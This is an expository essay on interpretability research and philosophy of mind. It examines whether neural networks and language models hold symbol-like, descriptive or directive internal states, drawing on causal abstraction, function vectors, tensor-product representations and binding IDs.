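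The theorem assumes that different inputs always produce different states, that some state in each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the program's variables in the right order. It also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently complex alignment can perform the program's entire computation itself, by recovering both inputs from their states, calculating what the program would do after the swap, and producing a new state that makes the network do the same.

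This also happens in practice. One of Sutter and colleagues' tasks uses sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed program has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Using complex alignments, they matched this program almost perfectly to untrained Pythia language models with random weights. They could also match it to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

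For the four-line program, the pointer program and the copied-value program could therefore both match the same network, each under its own alignment, even though the swap was supposed to decide between them. Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only linear alignments, but they may then miss variables that a network stores in other ways. If they allow more complex alignments, they have no agreed limit on how complex those can be. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never resolved it.

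Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it is a serious problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued much earlier that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements a program whenever some alignment exists, because the alignment lets someone control the network in the program's terms. But they deny that every program implemented in this sense explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should predict what happens with untried inputs. For example, if a child solves the same-or-different task by comparing two relations and can tell up from down, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows.

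One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. A complex alignment trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. Their linear alignments also tracked the abilities of a larger Pythia model much better than the complex ones did, approaching a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But they could give no principled reason to trust linear alignments, which sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did.

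Linear alignments can also give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The alignment was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, as it could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. Using it to change the subject's gender inside a Pythia model made the model favour the other form of the verb. The alignment had connected a direction that separates men from women with an unrelated direction that controls verbs. Unlike in the example from Makelov's group, the verb direction needn't be dormant, since a model can use it whenever it predicts a verb.

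Their other main case is more worrying because the proposed rule is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, and a language model might do so too. If it does, replacing its representation of the carry with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible alignment could. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions this alignment had found, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. If the model relied on the dimensions they found to carry, it should have got many more sums wrong.

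This shows that the swap was poor evidence that Llama has a carry variable. Llama may still have one, because it might have compensated for the deletion or might represent the carry non-linearly. The swap's effect also persisted on sums left out of the alignment's training, so testing on more examples of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem.

When Sutter and colleagues looked at real subject-verb agreement, they found that the states for singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs before anyone intervened. In the parasitic cases, by contrast, the two groups of states were clearly separated, but the difference between them had no effect until the researchers moved a state out of its usual region.

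A swap that gives 7 in the four-line program is therefore only initial evidence that the network uses pointers. The alignment should also work for variable names and digits it was not fitted to. If the network follows pointers only where the first-line shortcut would fail, deleting the pointer should make its answers to those programs wrong and leave its other answers mostly unchanged.

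## States that track the input and states that drive the output

On Millikan's theory, a state's function determines whether it describes something, directs something or does both. Probes and interventions can show that a state tracks a network's input and affects its output, but this does not establish the state's function. A language model has no ancestors, so the theory applies to it only if training can give its states functions, as natural selection does in organisms.

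### Can training give a state a function?

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that states inside a language model can be about the world outside language, even though the model has only received text. The argument uses two conditions from theories like Millikan's. A state must carry information about what it represents, and selection must have kept the state because it carries that information.

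What people write depends partly on the facts, so a model trained on their writing can acquire states that vary with those facts too. Similarly, most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

The second condition is harder to meet, because pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look at the further training companies give chatbots. Suppose judges pick the answer with fewer falsehoods from each pair, and training then makes answers like the chosen ones more probable. A state that helps the model give true answers will persist because of its relation to the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes have this effect too, when tracking something outside language is the most efficient way to predict the text.

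On this account, whether a state represents anything depends on the network's history. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if an untrained model's random starting weights happened to match a trained chatbot's exactly, its states would represent nothing, although it would give the same answers. No probe or swap could tell the two models apart, so experiments on a finished network can't establish a function without facts about its training.

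The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states have meaning, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaningful internal states are separate matters, because many simple animals have such states.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), say that training is similar enough to evolution to count as a form of selection. Training retains weights that reduce error, much as evolution retains traits that improve fitness. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error, but they don't think this difference matters, because both processes supply a standard of success.

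Another difference is that evolution sorts competing variants, while training modifies a single network. This difference seems not to matter if having a function only requires that a thing's past effects explain why it is still there. On that account, a component may have no function if it survived only because training didn't remove it. Activation patterns are temporary, but they can plausibly get functions from the weights that produce them, as a chameleon's colouring gets its function from the mechanism in its skin.

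### Facts or word statistics?

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is more cautious. Language models give similar vectors to the names of similar colours, so relations among the vectors partly mirror relations among the colours. But such correspondences are easy to find, and this one might be only a by-product of tracking how people use colour words, which also mirrors how the colours are related.

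Williams therefore asks whether later processing responds to the relations among the vectors, and whether the model's success depends on how well those relations match the world. The second question can't be answered without deciding what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict text, but fails if its task is to answer truthfully. Williams holds that models with only pre-training have the task of predicting text, and thinks that training on human judgements of honesty can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

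A model whose only task is to predict text might still represent the real capitals as a step towards that prediction. To test this, Williams suggests adjusting a model's states to match either the true pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs of words that most often occur together, which may include Australia and Sydney. If one adjustment improves the model's predictions more than the other, that would indicate that the model uses the structure it matches.

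In 2023, Chen, Gan and others pushed two models' states for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the cities' countries. As Williams points out, they did not compare this effect with that of disturbing word statistics. They also scored answers against the facts, although both models had only been trained to predict text.

Much of this dispute doesn't affect the four-line program. The value of b depends only on the program's text, so a state could have the function of tracking that value even if a language model couldn't represent anything outside language.

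### What a model of Othello represents

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Kenneth Li and others trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. At best, 99.99% of its moves were legal. When they retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, 99.98% were still legal, so it had not simply memorised sequences. Probes could read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

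Neel Nanda and others then found that a linear probe could read the board if it classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. When they edited the activations to change a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

*Representation in large language models* treats this as a clear case of representation, because the activations carry information that the model uses to play legally in a wide range of positions. The paper explicitly limits its definition to descriptive representations, and excludes directive rules such as "take every second right turn" because it says they carry no information. Goldstein and Levinstein also look for states that can be true or false, and leave open whether language models have stable dispositions to act.

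The pattern for a square looks descriptive by Millikan's standard, although neither work uses her terms. The contents of one square help determine whether many different moves are legal, but only together with the contents of other squares. The pattern alone therefore doesn't determine any particular output, much as the umbrella belief alone doesn't determine any particular action.

Even a genuine internal description of the board doesn't make Othello-GPT's computation symbolic, because a network can process such a description mainly through content-specific steps. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that Othello-GPT gets from the board to its moves through thousands of narrow rules. Late in a game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, it often computes its next move before it computes the board.

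### Features that respond and features that promote

Researchers often break a language model's activations down into features, which are directions in activation space, each active for only a small share of inputs. They can describe a feature by what activates it or by how it affects the output.

In 2024, Anthropic described a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature tracks the input in that it is active for images of the bridge and for mentions of it in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its original value, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and even said that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can drive the output. It is weaker evidence that driving the output is the feature's function, because a feature at ten times its usual strength may have effects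 that it never has in ordinary use.

Other features are easier to understand by their effect on the output. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a way to follow a computation from feature to feature. The method replaces a model's feed-forward networks with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them, and graphs the steps that lead from a prompt to the output. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) note in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that, in related work at Anthropic, some features fired when a text mentioned capital cities, while others fired just before the model named one. A natural label for the second kind is "say a capital".

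Someone who looked only at the words where a "say a capital" feature is active might miss what it does. It could be active at "is" in "the capital of Poland is" and at "to" in "the president flew home to", which have little in common apart from what comes next. To describe the feature by its effect on the output, a researcher can multiply its direction by the model's final matrix, which shows the tokens it directly promotes, or strengthen the feature and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts these graphs, announced an automatic labelling method called "Say _" in its newsletter, *The Residual Stream*.

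Both kinds of label assume that the feature corresponds to something people have a word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière warned in a 2026 blog post that a model's states might have contents that match no human concept.

The word "say" makes these features sound like instructions, but they could also be predictions. In pre-training, a model only assigns probabilities to the next token of existing text. If a feature promotes capitals and the next word is "beautiful", the feature is inaccurate in the way a description can be. When the model generates text, however, the feature helps produce what it predicts. On this interpretation, "a capital comes next" and "say a capital" could be one state with two directions of fit, like Millikan's example of an intention to go to the dentist.

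### How function vectors work

Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will probably pick up the task from the examples and continue with "dirty". Eric Todd and others showed in 2024 that a vector taken from a few attention heads can carry much of the information about which task to do. They called it a function vector.

Opiełka and colleagues extract function vectors as follows:

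1. They run the model on many prompts for a task and save each attention head's average output at the last position.
2. They run it on scrambled prompts, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", whose examples no longer show the relation.
3. They insert one head's saved average into a scrambled run and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. They choose the heads with the largest average effect and add their outputs together.

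For a head a, a scrambled prompt p̃ and a correct answer y, the effect in the third step is

$$P(y\mid \tilde p,\ a:=\bar a)-P(y\mid \tilde p)$$

where $\bar a$ is the saved average. If "dirty" has a probability of 5% in the scrambled run and 25% after the replacement, the head's effect is 20 percentage points. Most heads have an effect close to zero.

To use the resulting vector v, a researcher adds it to the residual stream at the last position of another prompt:

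$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

Here h is the residual stream and α sets the strength. The vector makes the model more likely to output the opposite of whatever word it is given. It can't simply be an instruction to output "dirty", because the average is taken over many prompts with different answers.

### The same task in another format

If a function vector stood for the antonym relation itself, it should stay much the same however the prompt presented the task. Opiełka and colleagues tested this on four models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. They used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each relation appeared in three formats, which were open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. They used 50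 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in all.

The function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In the larger Llama model, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means an identical direction. The vectors grouped mainly by format, but within each format they were also separated by relation.

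The researchers then looked for heads that responded to the relation regardless of format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and scored how well those similarities matched whether the two prompts used the same relation. They added the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to form what they call concept vectors. These vectors grouped mainly by relation, but format still had some effect, and vectors for prompts of the same question type had an average similarity of 0.55.

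The two methods picked out different heads, though mostly in similar layers. The top 20 heads from each method had none in common in the large Llama model, one in the large Qwen model, and one and four in the small models. Even the top 100 had only 6 and 13 in common in the large models.

To compare what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues gave the models ambiguous prompts, with three examples of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. The models tended to continue with translation, and the researchers tried to steer them back to the first relation. When the last word of the prompt was "salty", the large Llama model without steering gave 49% probability to the first part of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added an antonym vector.

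| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 (beginnings of French words for "sweet") | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 points |

Function vectors generally had a larger effect than concept vectors when they came from the same format as the prompt, but concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the models towards French almost as much as those from French prompts did, which suggests that function vectors carry a general signal for translation or a foreign language.

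Concept vectors had very little effect when a prompt contained no examples, and inserting the outputs of their heads didn't repair the scrambled prompts. They seem able to strengthen a task already present in the prompt, but not to introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the most abstract representations of a relation are largely separate from the states that drive performance.

### Which of these states direct anything?

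Ward counts a state as directive only if it could bring about its outcome through different behaviours, so a feature that only makes one token more likely is a trigger rather than a directive state. Neither Opiełka and colleagues nor the feature researchers discuss this condition, so the applications of it below are interpretations.

Function vectors are good candidates. The antonym vector leads to the opposite of the word in the prompt, such as "dirty" after "clean" or "sweet" after "salty". Its effect is also specific, since a vector from French prompts leads to French opposites. Williams describes a similar result from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who took a vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it in other prompts. It turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but had no effect in 37% of cases.

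One could object that these examples change the question along with the answer, whereas a monkey can grasp one object with several different movements. In the closest equivalent, Opiełka and colleagues took the outputs of heads from open-ended prompts, inserted them into multiple-choice prompts, and identified the same function-vector heads as before. An output that helps produce the word "cold" in one format can therefore help produce the letter beside "cold" in another. This is good evidence that these heads direct the model towards an outcome and do more than trigger a token.

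The opening bracket is harder to interpret. The multiple-choice prompts already ended with a bracket, so the next token was a letter. Perhaps the vector causes the model to answer in multiple-choice form, so the model starts with a bracket when the prompt doesn't supply one. Or the vector may only carry information about the bracket at the position it was taken from.

Function vectors probably both describe and direct. They vary with the relation in the examples, and they make the model apply that relation, much as the hen's call varies with the food's location and brings the chicks there. Bauer's test would be whether the model can use this information for anything else. A researcher could follow the examples with the question "What do these pairs have in common?" and check whether the answer depends on the same heads.

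Concept vectors carry information about the relation in a form that hardly depends on format. They may not be pure descriptions in Millikan's sense, however, because a description also needs a user, and it is unclear what uses them. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may either detect the relation and pass it on to the function heads, or be a backup that normally does little. If they pass it on, disabling them should weaken the function vectors, but if they are a backup, disabling them should make little difference until the function heads are disabled too.

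Opiełka and colleagues also say that concept vectors act as pointers to content stored elsewhere. Their steering results fit this claim but don't establish it, because a vector that directly favours English antonyms would also raise "sweet" in all three cases. To show that the vector is a pointer, researchers would have to change the content it supposedly points to, keep the vector fixed, and find that the output changes to match.

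## Structured representations stored in vectors

A function vector carries one thing, such as the antonym relation, while a symbol structure has to hold several things and record where each belongs. Suppose a network represents 5 by the vector (1, 0) and 7 by (0, 1). Adding the two gives (1, 1) for both "5, 7" and "7, 5", so the order is lost.

Using a separate vector for every combination, such as 5-in-first-place, would have the same fault as Fodor and Pylyshyn's separate units for John-as-subject and John-as-object. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky proposed building each combination by multiplying a vector for the filler, such as 5, by a vector for the role, such as first place.

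### Binding by multiplication

Let the role "first" be (0.6, 0.8) and the role "second" be (0.8, −0.6). To bind a filler to a role, multiply every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. This is the tensor product, and it gives a matrix. To represent a whole sequence, add up the matrices for its filler-role pairs. For "5, 7":

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

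The sequence "7, 5" gives the same two rows in the opposite order, so the two sequences now differ.

Multiplying the matrix by the vector for "first" gives the item in first place. The top row gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for 5. Multiplying by the vector for "second" gives (0, 1), the vector for 7.

The roles could also be variable names. The matrix could then record that a is 5 and c is 7, and multiplying it by a's vector would look up a's value. The lookup works the same way for any filler, including one that has never been bound to a before.

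### When the roles overlap

Reading out a filler this way works because the two role vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero. Multiplying by "first" returns the first filler, plus the second filler times the dot product of the two roles, which is zero.

If "second" were (1, 0) instead, its dot product with "first" would be 0.6, and reading out the first place would give (1, 0.6), which is the vector for 5 plus 0.6 times the vector for 7. This is still closer to 5 than to 7. But with a third role, (0, 1), whose dot product with "first" is 0.8, reading out the first place of "5, 7, 7" would give (1, 1.4). That is closer to 7, so the first place would be misread as 7.

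With only the two overlapping roles, the overlap can be corrected exactly. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses a separate "unbinding" vector for each role, whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other. For "first" it is (0, 1.25), and multiplying the matrix for "5, 7" by it gives exactly (1, 0). Such vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. Three roles in two dimensions are never linearly independent, so storing many roles exactly requires role vectors with many dimensions, although approximate readout can remain accurate without full independence.

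### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky's proposal was about how someone could design a network. Whether ordinary training produces anything similar is an empirical question, and McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, devised a test. It applies to networks with an encoder, which turns an input sequence into a single vector E, and a decoder, which produces the output from E. The researchers choose a set of roles and then fit

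$$E\approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

where the $f_i$ are filler vectors and the $r_i$ are role vectors. The matrix W and the vector b allow for the possibility that the network stores the structure in a stretched, rotated or shifted form. The fit adjusts all of these to bring the right-hand side as close as possible to the real encodings, without changing the network. The researchers then give the approximation to the original decoder and count how often the whole output is correct. They call this substitution accuracy.

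In 2018 they tried this on GRUs, a type of recurrent network, with sequences of up to six digits as inputs. The table shows the substitution accuracy, averaged over five training runs, for networks that read and write in one direction. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends.

| Task | Position from the left | Position from the right | Both positions | Same role for every digit |
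|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reversing | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Interleaving | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sorting | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The failures in this table are as important as the successes because they show that the method can't fit just any encoding. Even a reasonable choice of roles can leave the decoder with almost nothing it can use. The last row makes sense because input order is irrelevant to sorting, and those networks seem to have mostly discarded it.

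The results were less clear for other networks. No set of roles worked well for a network that read and wrote in both directions, though that network was itself only 83% accurate at copying. For four networks trained on real sentences, treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words did nearly as well as most of the structured alternatives. McCoy and colleagues suggested that these networks' training tasks may not have depended much on sentence structure.

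A poor fit can also mean that the researchers guessed the wrong roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, therefore trained a second network to assign the roles. They studied a GRU that translated commands such as "jump opposite left" into a series of actions with 98.47% accuracy. The best roles designed by hand reached a substitution accuracy of 44%. The learned roles reached 94.83% when a word could have a blend of several roles, and 92.44% when each word had to have exactly one.

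The learned roles were interpretable. Role 17, for instance, occurred in all commands containing "after" and in no others. Role 8 marked the last word before "after", and role 46 marked the last word of the whole command. Those words matter because they show whether to repeat an action twice or three times.

Soulos and colleagues then edited single constituents, a method they called constituent surgery. They took the encoding of "jump opposite left", subtracted the product for "opposite" in its role, added the product for "around", and passed the result to the decoder. The output changed from the actions for "jump opposite left" to those for "jump around left". Accuracy remained high even after several edits in a row.

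### Transformers and language models

McCoy (2025) extended the test beyond recurrent networks in the talk *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*. The task was to turn a list of numbers into words, either in order or in reverse, where "16 5 40" becomes "forty five sixteen". McCoy reported very close approximations for a GRU, a transformer and a multi-layer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network).

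In a similar experiment, McCoy and colleagues (2026) trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. A standard transformer keeps a separate vector for each letter, so it may never have to pack several letters into one. The researchers therefore also built a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder could read only the vector at the first position. They trained ten networks for each combination of task and architecture. When each letter's role combined its position from the left with its position from the right, average substitution accuracy was above 99% for every combination except the bottleneck transformer trained to reverse lists, where it was 97.3%.

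A scheme that used each letter's neighbours as its role performed worse on every task than the combined positions, even though it had 729 roles and they had 21. So having more adjustable vectors does not explain why the combined positions did better.

Language models are harder to test because they have no single vector that clearly stands for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues started with the vector at the full stop, where a model could in principle have encoded the whole sentence. For seven language models, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", a tensor product with roles for subject, verb and object could replace the real vector with no loss.

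For more complicated sentences, the decoder did better with the approximations than with the real vectors. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the approximations and 71% from the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of the structure, which the approximation cleans up. That seems plausible, but the decoder was separate from the language model, so this experiment can't show that GPT-OSS itself uses the structure.

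A second experiment addressed this. GPT-OSS did six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs and putting sentences into the passive. The researchers kept the vectors for the instructions but replaced those for the problem itself, at every layer, with tensor-product approximations. They got the best approximations by assuming that each token's vector holds information about that token and all earlier ones, with roles suited to the task, such as "second letter of the list assigned to x". With these approximations, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points.

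Constituent surgery also worked on GPT-OSS. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. Changing the filler 3 to 8 inside the model should change the answer to −34, and such edits succeeded 97.8% of the time. Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists" made the model continue the text as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". These role edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 89.2% of the time for prepositional phrases.

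The parasitic alignments that Sutter and colleagues found arose because the alignment was trained to make swaps change the output. McCoy and colleagues avoid this weakness by fitting their vectors only to resemble the network's own states. They don't train the edits to have the predicted effect, so a successful edit is better evidence that the network uses the structure.

A good fit doesn't show exactly which roles a network has, because roles that combine left and right positions can imitate roles that use only one of them. Several other proposed ways of binding vectors are also special cases of the formula above, so the network might be using any of them. The formula describes the vectors but doesn't explain how the network makes them, or how GPT-OSS gets from 3 × −4 to −12.

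The approximations are also less complete in language models than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to recurrent networks that copied or reversed six-number sequences. The tensor products explained about 94% of the variation in the encodings, and the decoder was right 99.97% of the time when given the approximation. For full-stop vectors in three language models, they report only that the approximations explained more than 60% of the variation. The unexplained part is large, though it may be irrelevant to the sentence's structure.

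### Do the fillers and roles really recur?

The formula could fit well even if the network stored 5-in-first-place and 5-in-second-place as unrelated items, because fitting can sometimes find vectors that mimic a separate entry for each pair. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out of the fitting data. For example, the data might include C in other places and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. If the network builds its representations from reusable parts, the fitted vectors for C and for third place should still combine correctly.

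If the network does not combine them systematically, the best strategy for n unfamiliar pairs is to place the leftover letters at random, which succeeds with probability 1/n!, or one in six for three pairs. The approximations did much better than this in every case except the standard transformer on interleaving and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

This is the most direct evidence so far for recurring constituents, the first of the four requirements for computing over symbols. It is weaker evidence for content-indifferent operations, because the networks themselves had seen every letter in every position. Other experiments have found that networks often fail on new combinations. For instance, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject, and the networks often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network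 might develop systematic representations only for the combinations it encounters in training. If so, someone studying the network could combine its fillers and roles more freely than the network can.

### Can these constituents be causes?

Smolensky had offered tensor products as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn long before these experiments. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin objected that tensor products don't have constituents in the sense needed to explain systematicity.

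When someone writes "John loves Mary", they also write "John". Fodor and McLaughlin make this a condition for being a classical constituent: the part must actually occur whenever the whole does. A network in the state for "5, 7" is in a single state from which one can calculate a vector for 5, but it isn't also in the state for "5". They argue that something that isn't there can't cause anything, so it would be a miracle if the network's behaviour depended on it.

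A small change to the worked example shows the force of this. Let 5 be (0.6, 0.8) and 7 be (0.8, −0.6), and keep the original roles. The matrix for "5, 7" is now

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

No entry in the matrix encodes only 5 or only 7. Binding a different pair of fillers to different roles, (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1), produces the same matrix. The matrix alone therefore doesn't determine which decomposition is the real one.

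In reply, Smolensky accepts much of this but denies that it is a problem. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (2012), he writes that in such a network "symbolic functions are computed, but not by symbolic computation". The network processes numbers that individually mean nothing, and no algorithm over symbols describes the steps between input and output. Symbols are still needed to specify which function the network computes.

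Reversing a two-item sequence is a simple example. Take the original matrix for "5, 7" and multiply it by a fixed matrix that exchanges the two roles:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.96&0.28\\0.28&-0.96\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The result is the matrix for "7, 5". The same multiplication reverses any two fillers without taking either one out, storing it and putting it back. Smolensky proves that a single linear transformation can also perform each of a large class of operations on tree structures, including taking trees apart and building new ones.

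Fodor (1997) argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution still doesn't work, because structures that cause nothing can't explain why thought is systematic. Aydede, however, questions in *Language of Thought* why it should matter whether a constituent is explicitly present if processing is sensitive to it anyway.

Constituent surgery bears on the causal half of this dispute. Subtracting one filler-role product and adding another changes the output as the symbolic description predicts. These constituents are therefore causes if a cause is something one can change in order to change an outcome, as causal abstraction assumes. In the modified example, surgery would also distinguish between the two decompositions, because only edits based on the fillers and roles that later layers respond to would reliably have the right effect.

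Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that surgery typically changes every number in the vector, and that only those numbers have causal effects. This is true, but without the fillers and roles we wouldn't know how to change the numbers to turn 3 into 8 and leave the rest of the sum alone. The experiments therefore undermine the claim that processing can depend only on constituents that occur separately. They don't show that the constituents meet Fodor and McLaughlin's condition, and by that standard a tensor product still isn't a classical symbol structure.

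Fodor and McLaughlin also demanded an explanation of why systematicity is necessary, not just possible. The experiments support them here, because the networks that sorted digits largely discarded order, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee structured representations. But the demand may be too strict. Hadley pointed out that if their analysis is correct, it probably also counts against every other connectionist system of the time.

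The objection is also weaker for transformers than for the networks Smolensky had in mind, because a transformer keeps a vector for each token. In the standard transformers trained on letters, one filler-role pair per vector was enough for a close fit, so each letter had its own state. In GPT-OSS, editing only the vectors at the token itself worked almost as well as the full edit for changing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. An item's identity seems to be stored mostly in the vectors at its own token, while information about how it relates to the other items is also spread across their vectors.

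## How attention binds values to names and looks them up

To bind values to names, a transformer has to mark in its residual stream which value goes with which name. A later query must find the mark, and attention must then copy the value to the last position.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave an early account of the binding step. They showed language models texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives each person-country pair a tag, called a binding ID, and adds it to the vectors for both the person and the country. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches Bob's.

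If the tag is simply added, the vector at country a in pair k is

$$\Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ is the tag. Names have a similar formula with tags of their own. Subtracting the vector for a country in the first pair from the vector for the same country in the second removes the country and leaves the difference between the two tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added or subtracted it to turn one tag into the other.

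In the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an early Meta language model, swapping the two countries' tags reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%. The model gave Bangkok for Alice and Paris for Bob. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect, while swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

Adding a tag to each country is enough to tell the pairs apart because a transformer keeps the two countries at separate positions, so it doesn't need Smolensky's multiplication. Addition would fail if the model had to pack both countries into one vector, because France with the first tag plus Thailand with the second gives the same sum as France with the second tag plus Thailand with the first.

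The tags also work across some tasks. With three pairs in the text, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with tags from other tasks. Tags from three of these tasks, including one about coloured shapes, gave 71% to 87% accuracy, compared with 88% for the original task's own tags and 33% for guessing. Tags from a task with short biographies gave only 47%. They also found that the model used a different mechanism for a question-answering task.

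When they altered the position information so that the two names seemed to have swapped places in the text, the answers hardly changed. This shows that a tag does not encode a token's position. It could still encode order, since the first pair always gets the first tag and the second pair gets the second. Qin Dai and others later found a subspace that encodes this order.

### Following a chain of assignments

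Answering a question about Alice requires following only one link, but the small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained has to follow as many as four. Some of the irrelevant assignments form chains that branch off the relevant chain.

Between training steps 1,200 and 14,000, the network relied on shortcuts. It was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on the first line, and about 65% of the time when it was on the second, because it had learned a similar shortcut for that line. The network developed the general mechanism in the last phase, from step 34,000 to 105,400. Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

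To see how the trained network follows a chain, take this program:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
print z
```

Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another number, such as 3, and swapped vectors from the new run into the original one, one position and layer at a time. By finding which swaps changed the output to 3, they traced the number from the "8" to the "b" at the end of the second line, the "q" at the end of the third, the "z" in the query, and then the final position.

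This is evidence that the network copies values rather than using pointers. During the swap, the first line of the original program still contains 8, so a pointer at the end of the second line would lead back to 8. The network seems to compute each line's value and store it on that line, although it might also use pointers.

A few attention heads perform most of this computation. Heads in the sixth and seventh layers, mainly the one Wu and colleagues label 6.5, handle the first step. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 handle the second and third, and three heads in layer 11 bring the result to the output. Head 8.3 contributes to both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses one operation to find a name's value instead of having a separate one for each link in the chain.

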